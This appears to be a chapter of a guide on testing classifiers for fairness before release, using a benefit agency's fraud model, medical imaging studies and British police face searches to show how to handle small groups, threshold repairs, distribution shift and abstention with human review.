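Small differences between models may be due to chance. At τ = 0.025, the gap in true positive rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the 1.8-point average doesn't show that the model treats men and women equally. The team should train each serious candidate several times, with different random starting points and different splits of the data, and compare candidates run by run, because a split that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others too. If two neighbouring budgets give very different results, the team can train more models with budgets in between.

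Before the team chooses a model, reviewers should compare each group's true and false positive rates, with and without an attack, with those of the ordinary model. The comparison shows which groups gain and lose, which a single figure for the gap between groups does not. The team can then apply the limits, weights or priorities it set in advance.

The chosen model will probably look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true error rate of 20% for the smallest group, and the team estimates each rate from 180 people in that group. Chance alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the estimates were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to have an error rate of about 14%. The effect is smaller but still present when all the candidates are tested on the same 180 people, since their mistakes overlap. The team therefore needs to measure the chosen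 model on a separate set of cases that wasn't used for training or choosing.

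## Testing before release

The team has now chosen a model and has a set of claims that it didn't use for training or selection. It uses those claims to test whether the model can go into service. The team sets the limits the model must meet, runs the model on the claims, and reports the results for each group with their uncertainty. It then repeats the test with altered and shifted inputs, and starts again after every repair.

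### Limits first, then unseen cases

The benefit agency has already set its limits. Before the test, it should also write down which groups each limit covers and what happens if the model fails. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), working at a large technology company, likewise separated the question of what trade-off a system should make from whether it makes that trade-off in practice.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that sort ultrasound images. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found accuracy gaps of more than 5 percentage points. None of the 78 set a fairness limit in advance, so no gap could count as a failure. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that hadn't supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

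A test can overstate how well a classifier handles unseen cases if the test data overlap with the training data. MIMIC, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, has 357,167 images of 61,927 patients. If a developer splits the images at random, many patients will have X-rays in both the training and test data, so the split has to be by patient. The inputs can also contain the answer. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Nithin Narla had to leave out the ratio of family income to the poverty line because the model was supposed to predict income. A model that scores far better than expected may be relying on a leak of this kind.

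### How uncertain a group's result is

If a model flags a share p of n people in a group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With a true rate of 30%, the margin shrinks slowly as the group grows:

| People in the group | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34 points |
| 30 | 16 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 250 | 6 points |
| 600 | 4 points |

The formula doesn't work for very small groups. If the model flags none of seven people, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the team knew the rate exactly. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models group by group, uses the Wilson interval for simple rates. This interval is 0% to 35% if the model flags none of the seven, and 8% to 64% if it flags two.

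Small groups also distort comparisons between groups. Measures such as the demographic parity difference use only the highest and lowest rates, and small groups produce extreme rates by chance. If the true rate is 30% in every group, the observed rate in a group of seven will be off by at least 27 percentage points about one time in five.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray model on 48 findings in Spanish images and compared how often it missed each finding in patients aged 18 to 40 and in patients over 80. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the gap was 100 percentage points, meaning the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. There were only 163 such cases across all ages, so at least one of the two groups was probably very small. The gap exceeded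 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings, which is harder to attribute to chance, although small groups will have inflated some of those gaps too.

A statistical test can take group size into account. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard test based on the bell curve. Otherwise, they simulate thousands of plausible pairs of rates from the data and check whether the range containing 95% of the differences includes zero. If 30% of all applicants are refused, six refusals in a group of ten are enough to show a disadvantage. If half are refused, it takes nine. If 90% are refused, even ten refusals out of ten are not enough, and the smallest group that can show a disadvantage has 35 members, all of them refused.

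This kind of test starts by assuming equal treatment and looks for evidence against it. That suits someone who is deciding whether to accuse an organisation of discrimination. It is a poor rule for releasing a model, because a small group will nearly always pass. A release test should put the burden on the model and allow three results:

- The model passes if the whole 95% interval is within the limit.
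- It fails if the whole interval is outside.
- The result is undecided if the interval crosses the limit.

Measuring the gap between two groups takes more data than measuring one group's rate, because both rates have sampling error. For a false positive rate of about 20%, a sample of 250 people with sound claims in each group is enough to measure each rate, but it measures the gap only to within 7 points. With that sample, the agency can't confirm that the gap is within a 5-point limit, even if the measured gap is zero. To confirm this when the measured gap is 2 points, it needs about 1,400 people in each group.

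Combining traits creates many small groups. Two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and testing each at the usual 5% level will produce about two false alarms. *meval* lets testers set a minimum group size and a maximum number of traits to combine, but the classifier may still treat the excluded groups badly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead estimates results for groups with fewer than 25 people by using information from related groups. The estimate for older Black women, for example, can draw on results for older women and for Black women. This helps only if the related groups are similar. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), another method designed for scarce data gave useful estimates for Black patients with only 11 false negatives, but the intervals for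 American Indian and Alaska Native patients were too wide to use.

A performance gap between groups needs an explanation even when it is well measured. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually still perform unequally, because the groups' data differ. When a model exceeds the limit set for the gap, testers should therefore look for the cause rather than close the gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best.

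### Altered and shifted inputs

For the robustness test, the team attacks only the fields a claimant could change and counts the results separately for each group. Suppose the model catches 80% of faulty claims from both salaried and seasonal workers. If the attack hides 10% of the caught claims from salaried workers and 30% of those from seasonal workers, the catch rates fall to 72% and 56%, a 16-point gap in a model that looked fair before the attack.

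To test for distribution shift, the team can train the classifier without the most recent months of claims, or without all the claims from one office, and then test it on those claims. This is more realistic than testing on a random sample, which resembles the training data by design. The team can also blank out fields that a new form might drop, but both tests only cover changes that somebody thought of.

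A shift can also change which model is best. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of a method for analysing retinal photographs when patients' group data are missing. On images like those in training, the simpler version did slightly better, with a balanced accuracy of 81.6%. On images from handheld cameras, its accuracy fell to 66.8%, while the more complex version reached 69.1%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but the complex version led by 8 points on a second measure. For anyone planning to change cameras, the simpler version's 15-point fall matters more than the difference between the two versions.

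### Group-specific thresholds

When a model fails a fairness limit, the quickest repair is to keep the model and set a separate decision threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this method in 2016, and Fairlearn offers it as ThresholdOptimizer. Unlike a fairness penalty, it needs no retraining, so an agency can use it on a model it bought. The program uses each person's score, true outcome and group to find the thresholds that perform best while meeting the chosen fairness measure.

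In the agency's first example, the classifier flagged 50% of group A and 32% of group B. To flag 41% of both, the program raises A's threshold and lowers B's. The number of faulty claims missed in group A, now 100, can only rise. In group B, flagging 41% means flagging 410 claims, but only 200 are faulty, so at least 210 flags must be wrong, up from 160.

Sometimes no threshold gives exactly the right rate, so the program flags some people at random. If a threshold of 0.6 flags 40% of a group and 0.5 flags 44%, the program can reach 41% by flagging everyone above 0.6 and a random quarter of those in between. Narla noticed this when identical runs gave different results. Two claimants with the same record can therefore get different decisions.

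The agency also needs to know every claimant's group when it makes the decision, whereas for testing it needs to know this only for a sample. And it will treat people with the same score differently because of their group, which Buselli notes the law sometimes forbids.

### When the repair helped and when it didn't

Narla, an independent researcher and the study's only author, tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations. They drew on seven public data sources, covering reoffending, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care and school marks. None involved a live system. With two or three types of model for each evaluation, there were 21 cases. These are the results when the program aimed for demographic parity:

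| Gap before the repair | Cases | Narrowed | Widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 to 9 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The best results came from the law school data, where one model's gap fell from 35 points to 3. Two of the eight evaluations used these data. If only one of the two is counted, there are 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12, depending on which one is kept.

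Narla concludes that teams should measure the gap first and be wary of repairing a model that is already nearly fair. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for the warning about repairs. The four near-equal cases come from two lending datasets. The three gaps that widened went from 1.8 points to 1.9, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. The last two are gaps between types of business rather than groups of people.

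The failures at the top of the table have a different explanation. The test data on reoffending included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the income data included five Alaska Natives. One of these tiny groups set the highest or lowest rate in nearly every comparison. For one model, the gap in the reoffending data went from 85.7 points to 57.1. These are six-sevenths and four-sevenths, the kind of figures that come from comparing seven people with one. Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records:

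| Data and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| Reoffending, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| Reoffending, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Income, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Income, random forest | 29.0 → 19.3 | 27.6 → 17.7 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

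With the dropped groups excluded, the repair narrowed the gap in all six cases, which raised the total for high-gap cases from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. Those groups held 8 of the 1,235 test records on reoffending and 30 of the 20,000 on income. Excluding them improves the method's average results but doesn't show that it treats those 38 people fairly.

The fourteenth case was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that predicted school results. The repair widened its gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. The program had chosen the thresholds on the training records, which the model had almost memorised, so its scores there were very different from its scores for new pupils. When Narla chose the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. The same change made the repair succeed on the health data, where it had previously failed. But it made the repair less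 effective for the other types of model, and Narla tried it on only these two datasets.

### Equal rates that hide a change for everyone

The consumer loan data show why a single ratio isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest. After the repair, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but predicted defaults had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of the borrowers the repaired model flagged did not default. A lender that refused everyone flagged would turn away about ten times as many people as before.

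The ratio also exaggerated the original problem. So few people were flagged at first that a ratio of 2.8 meant a difference of only 2.4 percentage points. Testers should report each group's rate so that readers can work out both the ratio and the difference.

Narla acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The original models used the standard 50% threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer looked for the thresholds with the highest balanced accuracy. The repair therefore changed the decision objective as well as adding a fairness rule.

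A short calculation suggests that the new objective matters a lot here. Balanced accuracy gives defaulters and repayers equal weight as groups. If 20% of borrowers default, each caught defaulter counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 in favor and each wrongly flagged repayer counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 against. Flagging a borrower with a default risk of p is therefore worthwhile if 5p > 1.25 × (1 − p), which means p is above 20%. Many more borrowers have a risk above 20% than above 50%, so predicted defaults would have jumped even without a fairness rule. The same flaw affects Narla's figures for lost accuracy, which reach 16 points in the law school data.

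A sound comparison needs three versions of the model: the original, one with only the new objective, and one with both the new objective and the fairness rule. The difference between the last two is the effect of the fairness rule. Narla didn't run the version with only the new objective, so the lending results show that parity can coexist with a drastic change for everyone, but not that the fairness rule caused the change.

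### Retesting after a repair

Any repair to a model can worsen something the team wasn't trying to fix. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* describes a pneumonia model that gave women more false alarms than men. Retraining reduced that gap and kept overall performance steady, so a team that retested only for false alarms would have judged it a success. But the model also became better at finding pneumonia, and it improved more for men, which widened the gap in missed cases.

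Some methods for reducing performance gaps between groups fail. *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model* (2024) tested several such methods on gaps by age, sex and assessment centre. None both reduced the gaps and improved performance for the worst-off group as intended, and most of the methods applied to age lowered performance overall and for the worst-off group.

A team should also compare the old and new models' predictions for each person. An update can raise overall accuracy while its new mistakes fall mainly on one group, which Buselli calls unfair regression. To measure it, testers take only the people whom the old model judged correctly, calculate the share in each group that the new model gets wrong, and subtract one group's share from the other's. In the COMPAS data, retraining on 3,240 records instead of 231 raised one model's accuracy from 57% to 74%,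 but the rate of new errors differed by 13 percentage points between white defendants and others. A training method that penalised such errors cut the difference to 5 points, but accuracy then reached only 64%. Buselli concludes that the method usually reduces accuracy only slightly, which is true of the other three datasets but not of COMPAS.

Each retest should use fresh claims where possible, because picking the best of many repairs on one test set exaggerates how well that repair works, just as picking the best of many models does.

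### Whether fairness survives a move

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a diagnostic model that works equally well for both sexes in a children's hospital. If another hospital uses it on adults, the result no longer applies, because anatomy and disease rates differ.

Which fairness results from testing still hold after release depends on how the data change. Suppose the share of faulty claims in group B doubles from 20% to 40%, but faulty and sound claims look the same as before. The classifier still catches 80% of faulty claims and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, so equalized odds still holds. Group B's flag rate rises from 32% to 44%, which cuts the parity gap with group A from 18 points to 6, and precision for group B rises from 50% to 73%. If the claims start to look different, equalized odds can fail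 too.

In practice, everything may change at once. For *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 US cases to recognise skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on new US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more common among them, and the photographs differed even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. The data met none of the requirements that would guarantee a transfer of fairness.

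Their second model predicted long stays in intensive care. They trained it on patients in general units and tested it in heart units at the same Boston hospital. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but people aged 45 to 64 went from being among the worst served in the general units to among the best served in the heart units. Testers have to compare results group by group, since the gap can stay the same size while the groups change places.

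Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this question, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In Boston, the ordinary models' miss rates differed by as much as 30 points between age groups, and several repair methods closed such gaps with little loss of accuracy. This result is better than the retinal study's, so success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another.

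The fairest model in Boston often wasn't the fairest elsewhere. Models that ranked high on accuracy in Boston also ranked high elsewhere, but fairness carried over only sometimes. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

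Yang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose a model using only home data. They froze each model's internal features and trained a second, simple model to predict the patient's group from them. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, choosing the model whose features were least predictive of the group led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹³, overstate the certainty because they appear to compare 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results. The evidence on race is limited because only one outside dataset recorded it. The researchers also chose a new decision threshold for each dataset, so a hospital that kept the old threshold could see larger changes.

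Retraining at the new site may not remove differences between groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that these differences grew when a model that predicts prolonged opioid use was moved to the US veterans' health system, where such use is more common. Some remained after retraining.

More varied training data have had better results. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added artificial images, balanced across groups, to the real ones. On chest X-rays from an outside source, this raised the AUC by 5.2% and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) With skin photographs, standard alterations such as colour changes improved accuracy but reduced fairness,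 while artificial images improved both at the outside site. But the image generator had been trained on unlabelled pictures from that site, so the site's data weren't entirely new.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained models first on 565,000 artificial X-rays and then on real ones. In tests at five institutions, this raised accuracy by 6.5% and reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between patient groups by 19.3%. Because about four-fifths of the gap remained, a hospital that buys such a model still has to test it on each group of its own patients.

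### A sample release decision

Suppose the agency tests its repaired model on 3,000 claims from salaried workers and 400 from seasonal workers. It also tests the model on 1,000 claims from an office that supplied no training data. It judges the results against the limits it set before training.

| Check | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000, salaried | At most 60 | 40 (34 to 48) | Pass |
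| Misses per 1,000, seasonal | At most 60 | 50 (33 to 76) | Undecided |
| Precision, salaried | At least 60% | 77% (73% to 80%) | Pass |
| Precision, seasonal | At least 60% | 79% (70% to 86%) | Pass |
| Gap in false positive rates | At most 5 points | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Pass |
| Gap in false negative rates | At most 5 points | 1 point (−8 to 10) | Undecided |
| Altered claims judged correctly, salaried | At least 70% | 81% (80% to 82%) | Pass |
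| Altered claims judged correctly, seasonal | At least 70% | 64% (59% to 69%) | Fail |
| Misses per 1,000, new office | At most 60 | 80 (65 to 98) | Fail |

Without the intervals, the agency would have passed both undecided checks. The gap in false negative rates was estimated from only 95 faulty seasonal claims. The agency would need about 1,800 seasonal claims to confirm that misses among seasonal workers are within the limit, if the measured rate stayed at 50.

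The model isn't ready for general release. The agency could use it for salaried workers at the offices it has tested, and leave seasonal claims and the new office to staff, provided staff do at least as well as the model. Meanwhile, the team can collect more seasonal claims and work on the model's weakness to altered claims. If the team changes the model, it has to fill in the whole table again, including the rows that passed.

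### Signs of a bad test

A reviewer can spot many faulty tests from the report alone:

- The limits have no date, or the date is later than the first results.
- The table gives rates without the number of people behind them. Gaps of 100 points, or rates such as 14% and 57% (one-seventh and four-sevenths), suggest very small groups.
- A group that appeared in the data review is missing from the results.
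- The report gives a gap or a ratio but not each group's rate before and after the repair.
- The thresholds come from the training records. Near-perfect accuracy on those records makes this especially risky.
- The repaired model differs from the original in more than the repair, such as a new objective or newer data.
- "No significant difference" counts as a pass, whatever the size of the group.
- The outside test used data from the same office, or the report gives only its overall accuracy.

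## Setting thresholds and sending cases to people

After the release test, the benefit agency uses its classifier for some claims and its staff for others. The decision threshold and the band of uncertain scores in which the system abstains and passes a claim to a person control that division. Staff can change either setting in minutes without retraining the model, but after a careless change the test results may no longer hold.

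### Deriving a threshold from harm

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being faulty. A false alarm does harm F and a missed faulty claim does harm M. Flagging the claim causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone causes p × M. Flagging is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites a range from 2.6 to more than 15 times, which gives thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. Two courts could therefore use the same accurate score and treat many defendants differently.

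Correct decisions can have costs too. Suppose an investigation takes £100 of staff time and causes a claimant with a sound claim £200 worth of delay and distress, while missing a faulty claim costs £1,000. Flagging a sound claim then costs £300 more than leaving it alone, and flagging a faulty one saves £900. The threshold is 300 / (300 + 900) = 25%.

The formula assumes calibrated scores. If only 10% of one group's claims with a score of 25% are faulty, the agency will investigate people whose real risk is well below its limit. The formula also assumes that an error harms everyone equally, but a delayed payment does more harm to someone with no savings.

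In practice, the number of investigators often sets the threshold. An agency can then use the formula to work out how that threshold weighs false alarms against misses. If staff can investigate 200 claims and the 200th-highest score is 60%, the agency is acting as if a false alarm did 1.5 times the harm of a miss. If it thinks the harm of a false alarm is relatively smaller than that, it needs more investigators.

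### How one threshold divides the errors

A threshold based on harm treats people with the same risk alike, but it can still produce very different error rates in different groups. Suppose that the scores are perfectly calibrated and take only three values:

| Risk that the claim is faulty | Claims in group A | Claims in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 700 |
| 20% | 300 | 250 |
| 70% | 400 | 50 |

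With a threshold of 50%, the agency flags only the claims in the bottom row. If it decides that a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 9% and the agency flags the claims in the middle row too.

| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Faulty claims missed, A | Faulty claims missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 2% | 21% | 71% |
| 9% | 56% | 24% | 4% | 29% |

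The lower threshold catches more faulty claims in both groups and halves the gap in miss rates, from 50 percentage points to 25. But it widens the gap in false positive rates from 17 points to 31, and more than half of the people in group A with sound claims now face an investigation. Separate thresholds for each group could even out one kind of error, but it would mean treating people with the same risk differently.

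### Face searches by the British police

British police have faced this choice with a system that searches for faces in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test explains how it works. Police submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The software scores how alike two faces are, and a threshold determines which photographs it returns. A trained operator examines the results. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer checks it again and looks for other evidence.

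The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, who included actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 it didn't, so any face the software returned was a false match. These are the shares of searches that found the right person and the shares that produced a false match:

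| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 they were only five times as common, but the gap between the two rates was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the lower threshold was fairer.

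At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A missed match can stall an investigation, which harms victims. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise, though the test included only 60 Black women. The laboratory said the gaps in false matches at that setting weren't statistically significant. It counts a system as equitable if its gaps aren't significant, which is a lenient rule when groups are small.

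A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, usually a person of the same sex and ethnicity as the one police are looking for. The laboratory estimated whose faces would wrongly appear at the top of the results, at a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests in the data it used but would make up 9% of the wrong faces, while white men accounted for 69% of arrests and would make up 29%. If police searched equally often for each group, Black women's share would be 37%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the software.

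Removing the threshold would spread wrong faces much more evenly across groups, but only by levelling down, because every search for someone outside the database would return wrong faces.

### The threshold that lasted a month

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the order was reversed the following month.

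The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 10% of searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match.

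The police had practical reasons for wanting the lower threshold. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying a suspect took about fourteen days without the technology and usually minutes with it. In one case, the force used it to arrest a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The Home Office also notes that no decision is based on the software alone. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

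Critics reply that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches also waste police time. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that forces had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, complained of secrecy. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the ICO learned of the bias only in the week before the statement, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

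The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 stopped producing a possible match. If only 150 of the 1,000 people were in the database, the higher threshold might have removed 410 results with only wrong faces and 10 with the right one. If 560 were in the database, it might have removed 420 correct matches. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 of every 100 correct matches, but most of the test photographs were clear, and real CCTV images are often poor. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. To find out, forces would have to count how many possible matches investigations later confirmed at each setting.

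The police's argument also depends on how well operators check the results. If they reject nearly every wrong face, a false match wastes a few minutes of work, and the harm formula supports a low threshold. The threshold should be higher if they often accept wrong faces, because innocent people then become suspects.

An official inspection has since found problems with those checks, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, and police did not always record their searches. Of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure recorded before the threshold went up was 56%, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

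The ICO has found similar weaknesses, calling compliance inconsistent and asking for better training, supervision and records, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, a different technology that scans people as they pass a camera, after the force itself identified possible problems with accuracy and bias.

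In November 2026, the government announced a watchdog that could ask a court to stop police forces that break the rules from using facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also promised independent bias tests and said that replacement software would be available to forces in 2027. It had earlier expected the software to be in operation in 2026.

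The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test identifies the new software as a product of the company Idemia. The Home Office now describes it as "without bias", but its earlier and more careful claim was that the software can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. That result will hold only if police keep to those settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports the same pattern in an earlier test of the London police's software. It made no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, but at 0.58 and below it made significantly more of them for Black people. (Different programs use different scales, so these thresholds aren't comparable with Cognitec's.)

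### When the classifier abstains

With a single threshold, the system must decide every case, including those it can barely tell apart. Abstention uses two thresholds instead. The system clears claims below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. Ferrara recommends abstaining when the system is uncertain as a practical safeguard.

The harm formula can set both thresholds. In the earlier example, wrongly clearing a faulty claim costs £900 and wrongly flagging a sound one costs £300. Suppose a reviewer always decides correctly and each review costs £60. If p is the probability that a claim is faulty, review is worthwhile when 900 × p and 300 × (1 − p) are both more than 60, which is when p is between 7% and 80%. If a review costs £150, the range shrinks to between 17% and 50%. Reviewers make mistakes, so the real range should be narrower.

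Abstention helps only when the classifier is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose it makes 100 errors among 1,000 people in group A and 200 among 1,000 in group B. The agency sends the 300 least certain cases in each group to staff, and each set contains 75 errors.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before abstention | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Error rate on the 700 cases still decided automatically | 3.6% | 17.9% | 14.3 points |
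| Error rate for all 1,000, if staff correct every error they see | 2.5% | 12.5% | 10 points |
| Error rate for all 1,000, if staff correct 80% of errors in A and 60% in B | 4% | 15.5% | 11.5 points |

The gap in automatic decisions grows because the classifier was uncertain about three-quarters of its errors in group A but only three-eighths of those in group B. It made the other 125 errors in group B with high confidence, so reviewers never see them. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, the gap only returns to 10 points, and people in group B are then five times as likely to suffer an error as those in group A, up from twice as likely.

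The agency may be able to use the same 600 reviews better. Suppose the most certain 100 of group A's referred cases contain 15 errors, and the next 100 cases in line for review in group B contain 30. If the agency moves 100 reviews from A to B, staff will review 15 more errors in total. The gap between the groups' error rates in automatic decisions will shrink from 14.3 percentage points to 10.8, with rates of 5% for A and 15.8% for B. However, group A will lose some protection, and more people in group B will have to wait for a decision.

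*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2021) found that, across five datasets of images and text, gaps in accuracy between groups often widened as models abstained more, even though average accuracy on the remaining cases improved. For some groups, accuracy fell. The problem was worst when a model had learned a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, blond hair was much more common among women than men, so a model could use a person's apparent sex as a clue to hair colour and make confident mistakes about blond men.

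Abstention can make a group's results worse. Suppose each prediction is scored by the model's confidence, with a positive score if the prediction is right and a negative score if it is wrong. In each of two groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 in the first group and −0.25 in the second. The model is then right 84% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, accuracy on the remaining cases rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second, where its confident predictions are wrong more often than its less confident ones. Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetrical curves of this kind, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model was right more than 50% of the time before any abstention, and lowers it if the model was right less often than that.

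They also found that abstention improved results for every group when they trained models for the worst-off group, so that accuracy was similar across groups from the start. Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, instead kept an existing classifier and chose which cases it should decline. Their method limits the gap between groups and how often the system abstains in each, and requires that no group's accuracy fall. Both methods apply to the cases that the model still decides, so they can't guarantee a good result for the people whose cases it refers.

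### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Even expert reviewers often defer to a score. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of images when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

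Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied their decisions when a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points with the staff's decisions and 20 with the algorithm's.

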